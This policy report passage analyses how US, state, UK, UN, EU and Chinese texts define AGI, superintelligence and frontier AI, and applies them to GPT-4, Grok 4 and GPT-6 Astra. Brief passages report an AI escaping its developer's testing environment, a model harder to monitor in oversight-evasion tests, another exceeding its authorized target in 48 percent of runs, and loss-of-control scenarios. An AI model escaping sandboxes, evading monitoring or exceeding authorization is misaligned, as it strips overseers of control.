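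Under the bill, a developer reaches "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Independent organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether very large developers meet this standard.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to help doctors save 2,000 lives, and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes. A model with the same risk that would save only 500 lives would fail unless its developer cut the chance of an attack below half a percent. The standard therefore allows more danger from more useful models. A system that counts as AGI would presumably bring enormous benefits, so its developer could argue for accepting a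 larger risk than anyone would accept from a chatbot.

The principle behind this is sensible, since people accept risks from vaccines and airliners for the same reason. But engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from decades of flights, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. If the assessor in the example had put the chance of an attack at 3 percent instead of 1, the useful model would have failed too, and there may be no good way to tell which figure is right. The bill also doesn't specify how to compare lives with other benefits, such as cheaper software. An assessor would at least have a reason to be careful, because it could lose its license if a model it verified turned out not to meet the standard.

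In its weapons provision, the bill replaces "expert-level" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The change removes the last real comparison with human ability. It also means that if anyone can use a chatbot, its help is arguably publicly available, however dangerous it is. A court would probably reject this argument, because a separate exception for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model".

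The FRONTIER Act makes a bigger change to the definition of a "critical safety incident". In the three states, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill removes that condition. One of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. If nobody was hurt, a developer in California might not have to report such an escape unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, the developer could have to report it simply as a loss of control.

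The power to revise the thresholds is harder to defend. An under secretary of commerce would review them at least every two years and set them so that the law covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The review would have to consider advances in algorithms, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the under secretary raise it, so Congress would have to act whenever a dangerous model needed fewer than 10^26 operations. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not suddenly bring them under the law.

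In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) writes that the bill would set obligations "according to what a system can do". The bill's assessments would examine a system's capabilities, but a company's compute, revenue and spending would determine whether it has any obligations. Saxena also reports that Trahan's office says the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September the bill was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

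## Definitions in British, international and Chinese documents

For a conference in 2023, the British government described frontier models by comparing models with each other, rather than by a numerical threshold like the 10^26 operations American legislators used.

The International AI Safety Report avoids relying on the term AGI because people disagree about what it means. A panel writing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly did define AGI, but its definition does not bind any country. Chinese officials use a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

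### Britain's "frontier AI"

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit at Bletchley Park that November, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" what "today's most advanced models" can do. Its glossary has entries for frontier AI, foundation models, narrow AI and mass automation, but not for AGI or superintelligence.

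The EU later put a similar comparison into its AI Act. In the British wording, "today's" is as ambiguous as "existing" in the defense act for 2026. If it refers to October 2023, when the government last updated the page, any model as good as GPT-4 will always count as frontier AI, including small models that are now cheap to run. The government probably meant the standard to rise as models improved, since it was still working out where the frontier was and where it might move.

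The word "match" can't have been meant strictly either. In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples, but most people who compared them at the time thought GPT-4, the strongest model in ChatGPT, was better than the model behind Bard. On a strict reading, only the best of the three would have qualified.

This looseness did no harm at a summit for about 100 people, because the organizers only had to choose guests and topics. The agenda also went beyond the definition to include some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, so delegates could have discussed the kind of protein-design model that might fall outside California's law.

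The discussion paper adds that frontier AI might one day use a technology other than large language models. A definition that compares models with each other would still work after such a change.

In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the British government used the same comparison to define "highly capable general-purpose AI". It added that such models generally ranged from novice to expert ability and that some were superhuman at a range of tasks. It therefore included models with superhuman abilities in this category instead of defining a separate one for them.

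In the blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), the futurist David Wood complains that the UK Parliament's informal all-party group on AI had "far too often sidestepped" AGI and superintelligence in favor of today's AI. He also quotes a petition from the campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. But the petition asks for binding regulation of "the most powerful AI systems", and ministers could regulate those without deciding whether any of them was superintelligent. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill similarly refers to superintelligence but would regulate systems that can be identified without that term.

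### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, helps run its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organizations, including China and the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), are about general-purpose AI. The interim report calls this "a much weaker concept" than AGI. The full edition warns that general-purpose AI "is not to be confused with" AGI, a term that "lacks a universal definition". It adds that people typically use AGI for a possible future system that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks,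 whereas several models were already general-purpose.

The lack of a universal definition is not a very good reason to avoid the term "AGI". "General-purpose AI" has no universal definition either, but the document chose one and could have done the same for AGI.

There were better reasons for the report not to focus on AGI. It was meant to summarize evidence, and researchers can only gather evidence about systems that exist. They can test whether a model helps a novice make a toxin without first deciding how close it is to AGI. The experts also disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. That disagreement would have affected every chapter of a report about AGI, but this report could describe the competing forecasts and then move on to current risks.

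Although the report avoids the term, its 2025 edition covers the danger that people associate with superintelligence under "loss of control", a category for hypothetical scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It reports broad agreement that the general-purpose AI of the time could not cause such a scenario, and wide disagreement about the next several years. The category depends on what happens to human control, so it could include a system that was worse than people at many tasks but very good at copying itself and hiding.

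At the start of its first chapter, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with systems "specialised for one specific function or domain", whereas the 2025 edition contrasted it with AGI. The 2026 report even counts models like AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose. It includes them because people can adapt them to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small protein-like molecules.

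AlphaFold 3 works only on molecules and can't write a letter or do arithmetic, so it wouldn't count as an AGI. Its use as an example of "general-purpose" AI shows that the term can cover systems with a narrow range of abilities. The term's meaning also varies between documents, since AlphaFold 3 would have trouble meeting the EU's requirement of "significant generality".

The 2026 edition also gives a practical reason to distrust a single threshold at human level. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged". When they wrote, leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardized tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science, but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic mistakes during a long job. Pre-release test results also often seemed to overstate how useful a system would be at real work. Two officials applying a definition like Senator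 Rounds's, which requires AI to match people at "most cognitive tasks", could therefore disagree about whether the same system qualified if one relied on exam results and the other watched it do a week of office work.

The 2026 edition presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress by 2030. Readers can prepare for each scenario without knowing which, if any, includes AGI.

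The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, also measure AI against people. They rate AI in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, creativity and vision. Each area has five levels, the highest of which is roughly full human ability. The OECD placed the best systems of the time at level 2 or 3. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, it included physical skills, with separate scales for handling objects and for robotics. A government could use these scales to follow progress in a particular area. It would still have to choose which areas count, and what level a system must reach in each, to turn them into a legal definition of AGI.

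### The panel for former presidents of the General Assembly

Bengio also belonged to a panel that did define AGI, and he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. He has worked on three documents that each treat the term differently. Their purposes explain some of the difference, since a panel asked to write about AGI can hardly leave it undefined, while a survey of evidence can.

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, asked for the panel at its 2024 meeting in Seoul because earlier international work had concentrated on narrower forms of AI. Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures research group called the Millennium Project, chaired the nine-member panel. The other members included Lan Xue from China, Jaan Tallinn from Estonia and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the AI textbook behind part of the FUTURE of AI Act's definition.

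The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the finished report in May. The panel had formally submitted the report to the President of the General Assembly, but that did not make it a decision of the Assembly. The Council's members no longer hold the office that gave them their seats, and they can't bind any government. The influence of the report's definition of AGI therefore depends on its authors' reputations.

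The Council, the panel and its chair have not described AGI in the same way each time.

| Source | Description of AGI |
|---|---|
| The Council's mandate for the panel, 2024, as dw2 quotes it | General-purpose AI that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously", solving many new problems about as well as people or better |
| The panel's report, 2025, in Dutch translation (UNCPGA (2025)) | Systems that equal or exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks |
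| The Millennium Project's announcement, 2025 | Systems capable of "matching or surpassing human intelligence across a broad range of tasks" |
| "Early AGI" in the chair's slides for the Council, 2026 | Systems "equaling or surpassing human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks" |

The mandate states that there is "no universally accepted definition of AGI" and then describes what it says most AGI experts agree on. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence, its description combines autonomy, self-modification and a comparison with people. The panel kept only the comparison, so a system that could do most mental work but couldn't change its own code would be an AGI under the report's definition but not under the mandate's.

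The announcement's "broad range" is easier to meet than the report's "most". The same difference arose when Sanders and Casar changed their bill in the opposite direction. "Diverse" is even easier to meet than "broad range", because a handful of quite different tasks could be enough.

These differences affect whether AGI counts as already existing. The mandate says it "does not exist yet", and the panel thought it might well arrive within the decade. Glenn (2026) writes in his slides, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that by the definition of early AGI, "some say we have achieved AGI". AI had improved a great deal in two years, but the definition had also become easier to meet.

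Glenn moved self-modification to a second stage. His "mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, which he thought people could achieve in two to five years. In "later AGI", the technology becomes superintelligence beyond human control. The stages help readers see which danger Glenn has in mind, since he warns that an unregulated mid AGI might be impossible to turn off. They would work less well in a law because self-improvement is a matter of degree, which is also a problem for the Sanders–Casar bill.

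### What the panel wanted to do with the term

The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, where governments would discuss four proposals. Some of these would need much more precise definitions than others.

An observatory to track research and warn governments could work with the panel's loose definition, because its staff could report a worrying ability in any system, as the Pentagon's AGI committee can. The feasibility study for a UN agency wouldn't need a precise definition either, since the study itself could propose one.

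The other two proposals are a certification system for safe AGI and a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves many details for later. Certifiers would have to know which systems to examine. The panel wanted the convention to set out risk tiers and "red lines or tripwires" for AGI development. Governments would need to agree on the tests for each tier, and the phrase "most cognitive tasks" does not specify which tests to use.

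One topic for discussion in Glenn's slides is asking the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, to write model legislation for licensing the development and use of AGI. In any country that adopted the model, the definition of AGI would determine who needed a license, and companies would need to be able to apply that definition before training a system.

Glenn also lists four conditions for shutting a system down, which he attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. The system must be able to improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Testers could check for each condition separately, without comparing the system to people. But a system that met three of the conditions might already be dangerous, and might be hard to stop once it met the fourth. The list would be more useful for regulation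 if officials had to act before a system met all four.

Other parts of the UN give AGI less attention. The General Assembly has a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. According to Glenn, Bengio regretted that this panel had no working group on AGI. One group was looking at misalignment and related safety issues, but Bengio said the members worried much more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Some members, including academics with no ties to industry, objected to addressing more hypothetical dangers.

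UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reports that the scientific panel's first assessment, published in July, covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, security and child safety. None of the areas' titles mentions AGI. The objectors have a reasonable case, since many governments have to deal with fraud and job losses now. But governments also need time to prepare for systems that don't exist yet, and negotiating a treaty can take many years.

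### One Chinese term with two meanings

The 2025 edition warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an English article from a German news site, explains general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence". A reader could easily conclude that more than 100 experts had assessed AGI. The English terms are similar, but a careful writer can distinguish them.

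The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "in general use", and can describe a spare part that fits many machines. The whole term can therefore mean either a machine with general intelligence like a person's or AI that people can use for many purposes. Economists writing in Chinese add *mudi*, "purpose", after *tongyong* when they call electricity a general-purpose technology. Adding *mudi* to the AI term would remove most of the ambiguity, but officials often leave it out.

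On April 28, 2023, the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, discussed the economy. In a statement afterwards, it told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, to create an environment for innovation and to guard against risks.

The sentence can be translated as referring to either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The first translation suggests that China's leaders endorsed building a machine that equals people, while the second suggests that they supported an industry that had attracted worldwide attention since OpenAI released ChatGPT five months earlier. The meeting's economic subject makes the second reading somewhat more likely, but not certain, since a government could also want AGI for economic reasons.

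Beijing's city government used the same term the next month in the title of its measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This document is much longer, so it gives translators more context. Most of its 21 measures deal with computing power, training data, large models and their uses. The city wanted to apply the technology in public services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving vehicles and city management. Officials could start all this with existing models, so "general-purpose AI" is a good translation of the term in most of the document.

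That translation doesn't fit every part of the measures, which also call for research into new paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, such as AI in robot bodies and AI modeled on the brain. Scientists who hope to build AGI have long been interested in both. A city that only wanted better hospital chatbots would have less reason to fund them. The drafters may have seen no need to choose between the two meanings, because they saw current large models as a step toward more general intelligence.

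Using one English term throughout will therefore mislead readers in some passages. "Artificial general intelligence" makes the hospital projects sound like part of a race to build a human-level machine, while "general-purpose AI" understates the aims of the more ambitious research. Translators would do better to give the Chinese term once, explain both meanings and then choose the English term that fits each passage.

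The ambiguity makes it even harder for the Pentagon's AGI committee to judge what China is pursuing. Officials who searched translated Chinese documents for "AGI" could find hundreds of matches in one translator's work and almost none in another's. They would learn more from what a Chinese program funds. A grant to connect an existing model to hospital records is weak evidence of an attempt to build AGI, whatever the grant is called. A large project to build a model that learns continually and runs its own experiments would be much stronger evidence.

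This ambiguity would matter more in a treaty. UN conventions normally have official texts in six languages, including Chinese, and each text has equal authority. Suppose the framework convention that Glenn's panel proposed banned developing AGI without a licence, and the Chinese text used *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI, without defining it. A Chinese company could worry that the ban covered its ordinary chatbot, while an American company reading the English text would assume that its own was exempt. Copying the panel's definition into both texts would solve this part of the problem, because "most cognitive tasks" excludes a simple chatbot in either language.

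## The definitions applied to the same AI systems

A phrase like "most cognitive tasks" is much harder to apply to the strongest models than to a simple chatbot. Three useful test cases are OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023; Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, released in July 2025; and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

Some of these definitions come from bills that never passed, and the laws in force are newer than GPT-4. The table therefore shows only whether each system fits the wording, regardless of dates. The verdicts are this report's interpretation, and a court or agency could disagree.

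| Definition | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE of AI Act, AGI, read literally | No | No | No |
| Same, without "notional future" | No | Probably not | Depends on who judges |
| U.S.-China commission, AGI, read literally | No | No | No |
| Same, read generously | No | No | Probably not |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | No | Probably not | Depends on who judges |
| Sanders–Casar, September 3 | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges | Probably yes |
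| Sanders–Casar, September 23 | Probably not | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |
| S. 2938, advanced AI system | No | Yes | Very probably |
| California's SB 53, frontier model | No | Yes | Very probably |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes, unless rebutted | Very probably, unless rebutted |

### The compute thresholds

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the one in S. 2938 and SB 53. GPT-4 would therefore face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but would not be a frontier model in California. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill also starts at 10^25 operations, so it would cover a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.

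The European classification is the less certain of the two. GPT-4 would fall below the threshold if Epoch's estimate were a little more than twice the true figure. OpenAI could also try to rebut the presumption by arguing that a 2023 model no longer matches the most advanced ones.

Grok 4 is easier to classify because its estimated training compute is well above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations as 100 times larger than Grok 4's, which implies about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Even if that estimate were four times too high, Grok 4 would still exceed the threshold. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. If current trends continue, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the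 start of 2030.

There appears to be no published estimate of Astra's training compute. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size either. Outsiders also cannot assume that a newer and better model took more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for the older GPT-4.5. If a company discloses nothing about how it trained a closed model, outsiders cannot apply the threshold.

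OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run ever, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, identified the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Epoch assumes that 3.7 million chips of this kind can do 2 × 10^22 operations a second and that a training run gets about 30 percent of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in less than a day, reach 10^26 in about a week, and reach about 1.4 × 10^27 in 100 days.

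Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted or how many of the chips it used throughout. But even at a third of that speed, Astra would have crossed the American threshold in three weeks, and OpenAI's largest run very likely lasted at least that long. This estimate is good enough for the table above, but an agency that wanted to fine OpenAI would need the company's records.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

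ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is one of the more direct tests for definitions that compare machines with people, because the foundation also gave it to people. Players get a series of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

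ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in a setup that used OpenAI's own features. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and in it Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's features preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With those features and the highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

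The effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, also affected Astra's score. In the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5 percent on low effort and 62.7 percent on maximum. With OpenAI's features, it never scored below 96.7 percent.

An official applying a legal definition would have to choose among these results. The definitions in the 2017 bill, the commission's report and the Sanders–Casar bill all refer to "systems", which presumably include the memory features their developers built for them, so the higher score fits these definitions better. If a law covered only the model, the lower score would be better evidence. The setup can also greatly change the scores of weaker models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes to the setup for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

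None of the legal definitions specifies, either, whether a machine that matches people has to do so at a similar price. Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Even the higher score is limited evidence of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. Mastering them shows an ability to learn quickly, but not an ability to do tasks such as negotiating a lease or raising a child.

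The test also no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November 2026, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97 percent. It lists Grok 4.5, a successor to Grok 4, at 0.32 percent in July. The table does not give the setup for each score, but Grok 4.5's result suggests that Grok 4 would have done very badly.

### How long a system can work alone

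S. 2938 requires a superintelligence to operate autonomously for "long stretches of time". The closest public measure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon therefore means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, not that it can run for four hours without help.

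*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was about 3 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

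METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. The choice of tasks also affects lower measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR introduced a new suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. If a law had banned models above a threshold between the old and new estimates for GPT-5, the change of tasks alone would have made the model illegal.

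Lee points out that these tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas employees often have to work out what the job is, deal with other people and cope with goals that change partway through.

OpenAI's internal results suggest the difference is large. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, the agents' success rate falls below half on tasks far shorter than the 12 hours at which METR estimated an older model would succeed half the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real jobs.

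Naam's argument is strong for this kind of work, but a single average hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An official could cite the monitoring result to call the agents autonomous, and the company's lawyer could cite the coding result to dispute that.

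In November, the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in its title that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

### Expert tests

Astra scores near the maximum on some tests written for experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build software attacks. Few people could come close to the mathematics score, so it is good evidence that Astra exceeds most humans in that domain, but it is not evidence about the other domains a court would have to count.

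Astra does less well at ordinary office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a job with many steps. These percentages alone do not show how Astra compares with people. Its score on Agents' Last Exam would be better than office workers' if they averaged 50 percent, but far worse if they averaged 90.

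It also matters who reports a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's stated hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The changes may have been honest corrections, but a regulator could hardly base a ban on figures that a company can edit on its own web page.

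The EU's comparison between models is hard to apply when different models lead in different fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* places Astra first on Epoch's overall capabilities index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. If a model had to match the best in every field to have "high-impact capabilities", neither would qualify. The European Commission can use the compute presumption without first settling whether the definition requires this.

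### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the arrival of AGI to that model. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters. He also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In another interview, quoted by PC Gamer, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the threshold might lie at Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

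Huang was less cautious and said that "AGI has arrived". His company sells AI chips, and Brockman's company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, so both men had reason to want people to believe this. Business Standard reported that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The Next Web quotes Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

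Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism from independent researchers, who think Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That could help explain the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent. It is a weaker explanation for Astra's 62.7 percent in the neutral setup, which is still twice what Claude Opus 5 had scored in July.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Brockman and ARC Prize could accept the same test results and still disagree, because OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize's definition refers to any skill.

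### How the human comparisons come out

The 2017 bill describes AGI as a "notional future" system, which excludes all three systems if read literally. Even without those words, GPT-4 would not qualify because it could not sustain most tasks that take a person more than a few minutes. Astra might meet the cognitive requirement, but the bill also requires emotional and social behavior. OpenAI's launch claims cover computer use, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not whether Astra can calm an angry customer or notice that a friend is upset. To assess those abilities, an official would have to commission new tests or rely on people's impressions of a fluent chatbot, which vary.

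Of the definitions that compare AI with humans, the China commission's gives the clearest answer. Read literally, it excludes all three systems, as it would any machine. Even on the generous reading, one clear failure in any cognitive domain excludes a system. OpenAI's agents probably have such a failure, since they still fail at most research jobs of four to eight hours. The definition is easy to apply while machines fall short, but it would become very hard to apply later, because someone would have to check every domain before concluding that a system qualifies.

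Under S. 2938's definition of superintelligence, only GPT-4, the oldest system, clearly does not qualify. Its time horizon of 4 minutes is too short to meet the autonomy requirement. Grok 4 probably fails too, if its time horizon was close to the 3 hours of GPT-5, which was released a month later. An official could cite Astra's ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics results as evidence of human-level performance, while a skeptic could cite its results on the office benchmarks as evidence against it.

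Evidence on self-modification is just as divided. In a November review of Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic founder's statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the bill requires only that a system "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape control. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, which supports covering it. However, in a new OpenAI test, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time.

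The Sanders–Casar wording of September 3 is the easiest superintelligence definition to meet. Astra at least matches ordinary people at mathematics, programming, finding software flaws and learning unfamiliar games, and a court could well call that "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could even try the same argument with GPT-4, which translated, summarized and answered factual questions about as well as many adults. The defense would cite GPT-4's score of 27 percent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

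Under the September 23 wording, whether a system qualifies depends on which domains are counted and which people it is compared with. If the domains are school and university subjects and the people are average adults, Astra almost certainly qualifies, and Grok 4 may as well. If the domains are occupations and the people are good professionals, Astra probably does not qualify, given its results on office work.

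Both versions also cover a system powerful enough to disempower humanity. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That ability is dangerous, but it falls far short of showing that Astra could disempower humanity, and there is even less reason to think GPT-4 or Grok 4 could.

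### Products already on sale

OpenAI sells Astra to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers. If Congress had enacted the September 3 wording, OpenAI would probably have been selling an illegal product, even though it describes Astra as its most aligned model and the sponsors say they are targeting a mind beyond human control. The September 23 wording might have the same effect if a court compared Astra with average adults. Senator Rounds's definition of AGI could cover Astra even more easily, since it requires only the "potential" to match people across most cognitive tasks, but his bill would only have had a committee study AGI.

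The compute definitions also cover products on sale, as their drafters intended. Grok 4 is a frontier model under SB 53 regardless of how capable it is.

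## Why drafters choose capability lists, compute or deferral

Most of the laws in force on the strongest AI models use compute thresholds to identify dangerous AI, although the number of training operations doesn't show what a model can do. Comparisons between AI and people appear mainly in bills and reports. Drafters had legal and practical reasons for these choices, and probably political ones, which are harder to document.

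### Fair notice and legal certainty

American courts can strike down a criminal law if people cannot tell what it forbids. Schuett quotes the Supreme Court's best-known statement of the rule, from 1926, which says that a law denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The case concerned an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court objected that employers paid a range of rates and that nobody could say where a locality ended.

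A ban on AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" has both weaknesses, because human ability varies at least as much as wages do and a domain has no clearer boundary than a locality. Courts also worry that vague laws let officials choose whom to punish. Under such a ban, a government could prosecute an AI company it disliked and ignore a rival with an equally capable model.

A challenge to such a ban might still fail. Courts often uphold laws that use words like "reasonable" or "substantial risk", as long as a jury applies them to actual events. When the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law in 2015, its main objection was that judges had to imagine a typical version of a crime and estimate how risky it was. A jury in a superintelligence case would have a real system and its test results to consider. The ban would be even more likely to survive if it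 applied only to developers who knew what they were building, since judges tolerate more vagueness in a law that requires knowledge. A company whose system outdid the leading experts in every field could hardly claim it had to guess whether the ban applied. The wording is most open to challenge when a system is near the threshold, as the first illegal one probably would be.

The EU's principle of legal certainty also applies to rules that carry no prison sentence. Schuett quotes a 2009 judgment in which the EU's top court required that people be able to "ascertain unequivocally" their rights and obligations. European courts accept that a business may need a lawyer to do this, but a lawyer would struggle to tell a company whether its model meets the AI Act's definition by matching "the most advanced" models. The presumption at 10^25 operations at least gives the lawyer a number to start from.

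Legal certainty explains the Hawley–Blumenthal bill well, because the bill's daily fine depends on compute and its comparison between AI and people mostly guides a study. It doesn't explain why Sanders and Casar attached a prison sentence to such a comparison. It also does little to explain capability lists, because "deceive humans" is hardly clearer than "exceeds humans".

### What a developer can know before training

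A developer can estimate a planned model's training compute, but it can't know everything the finished model will be able to do. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that people may not know all of a model's abilities even after it is finished. A law that imposes duties before training therefore needs a measure such as training compute. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, a company would have to determine whether it needed a charter before it had a model to test.

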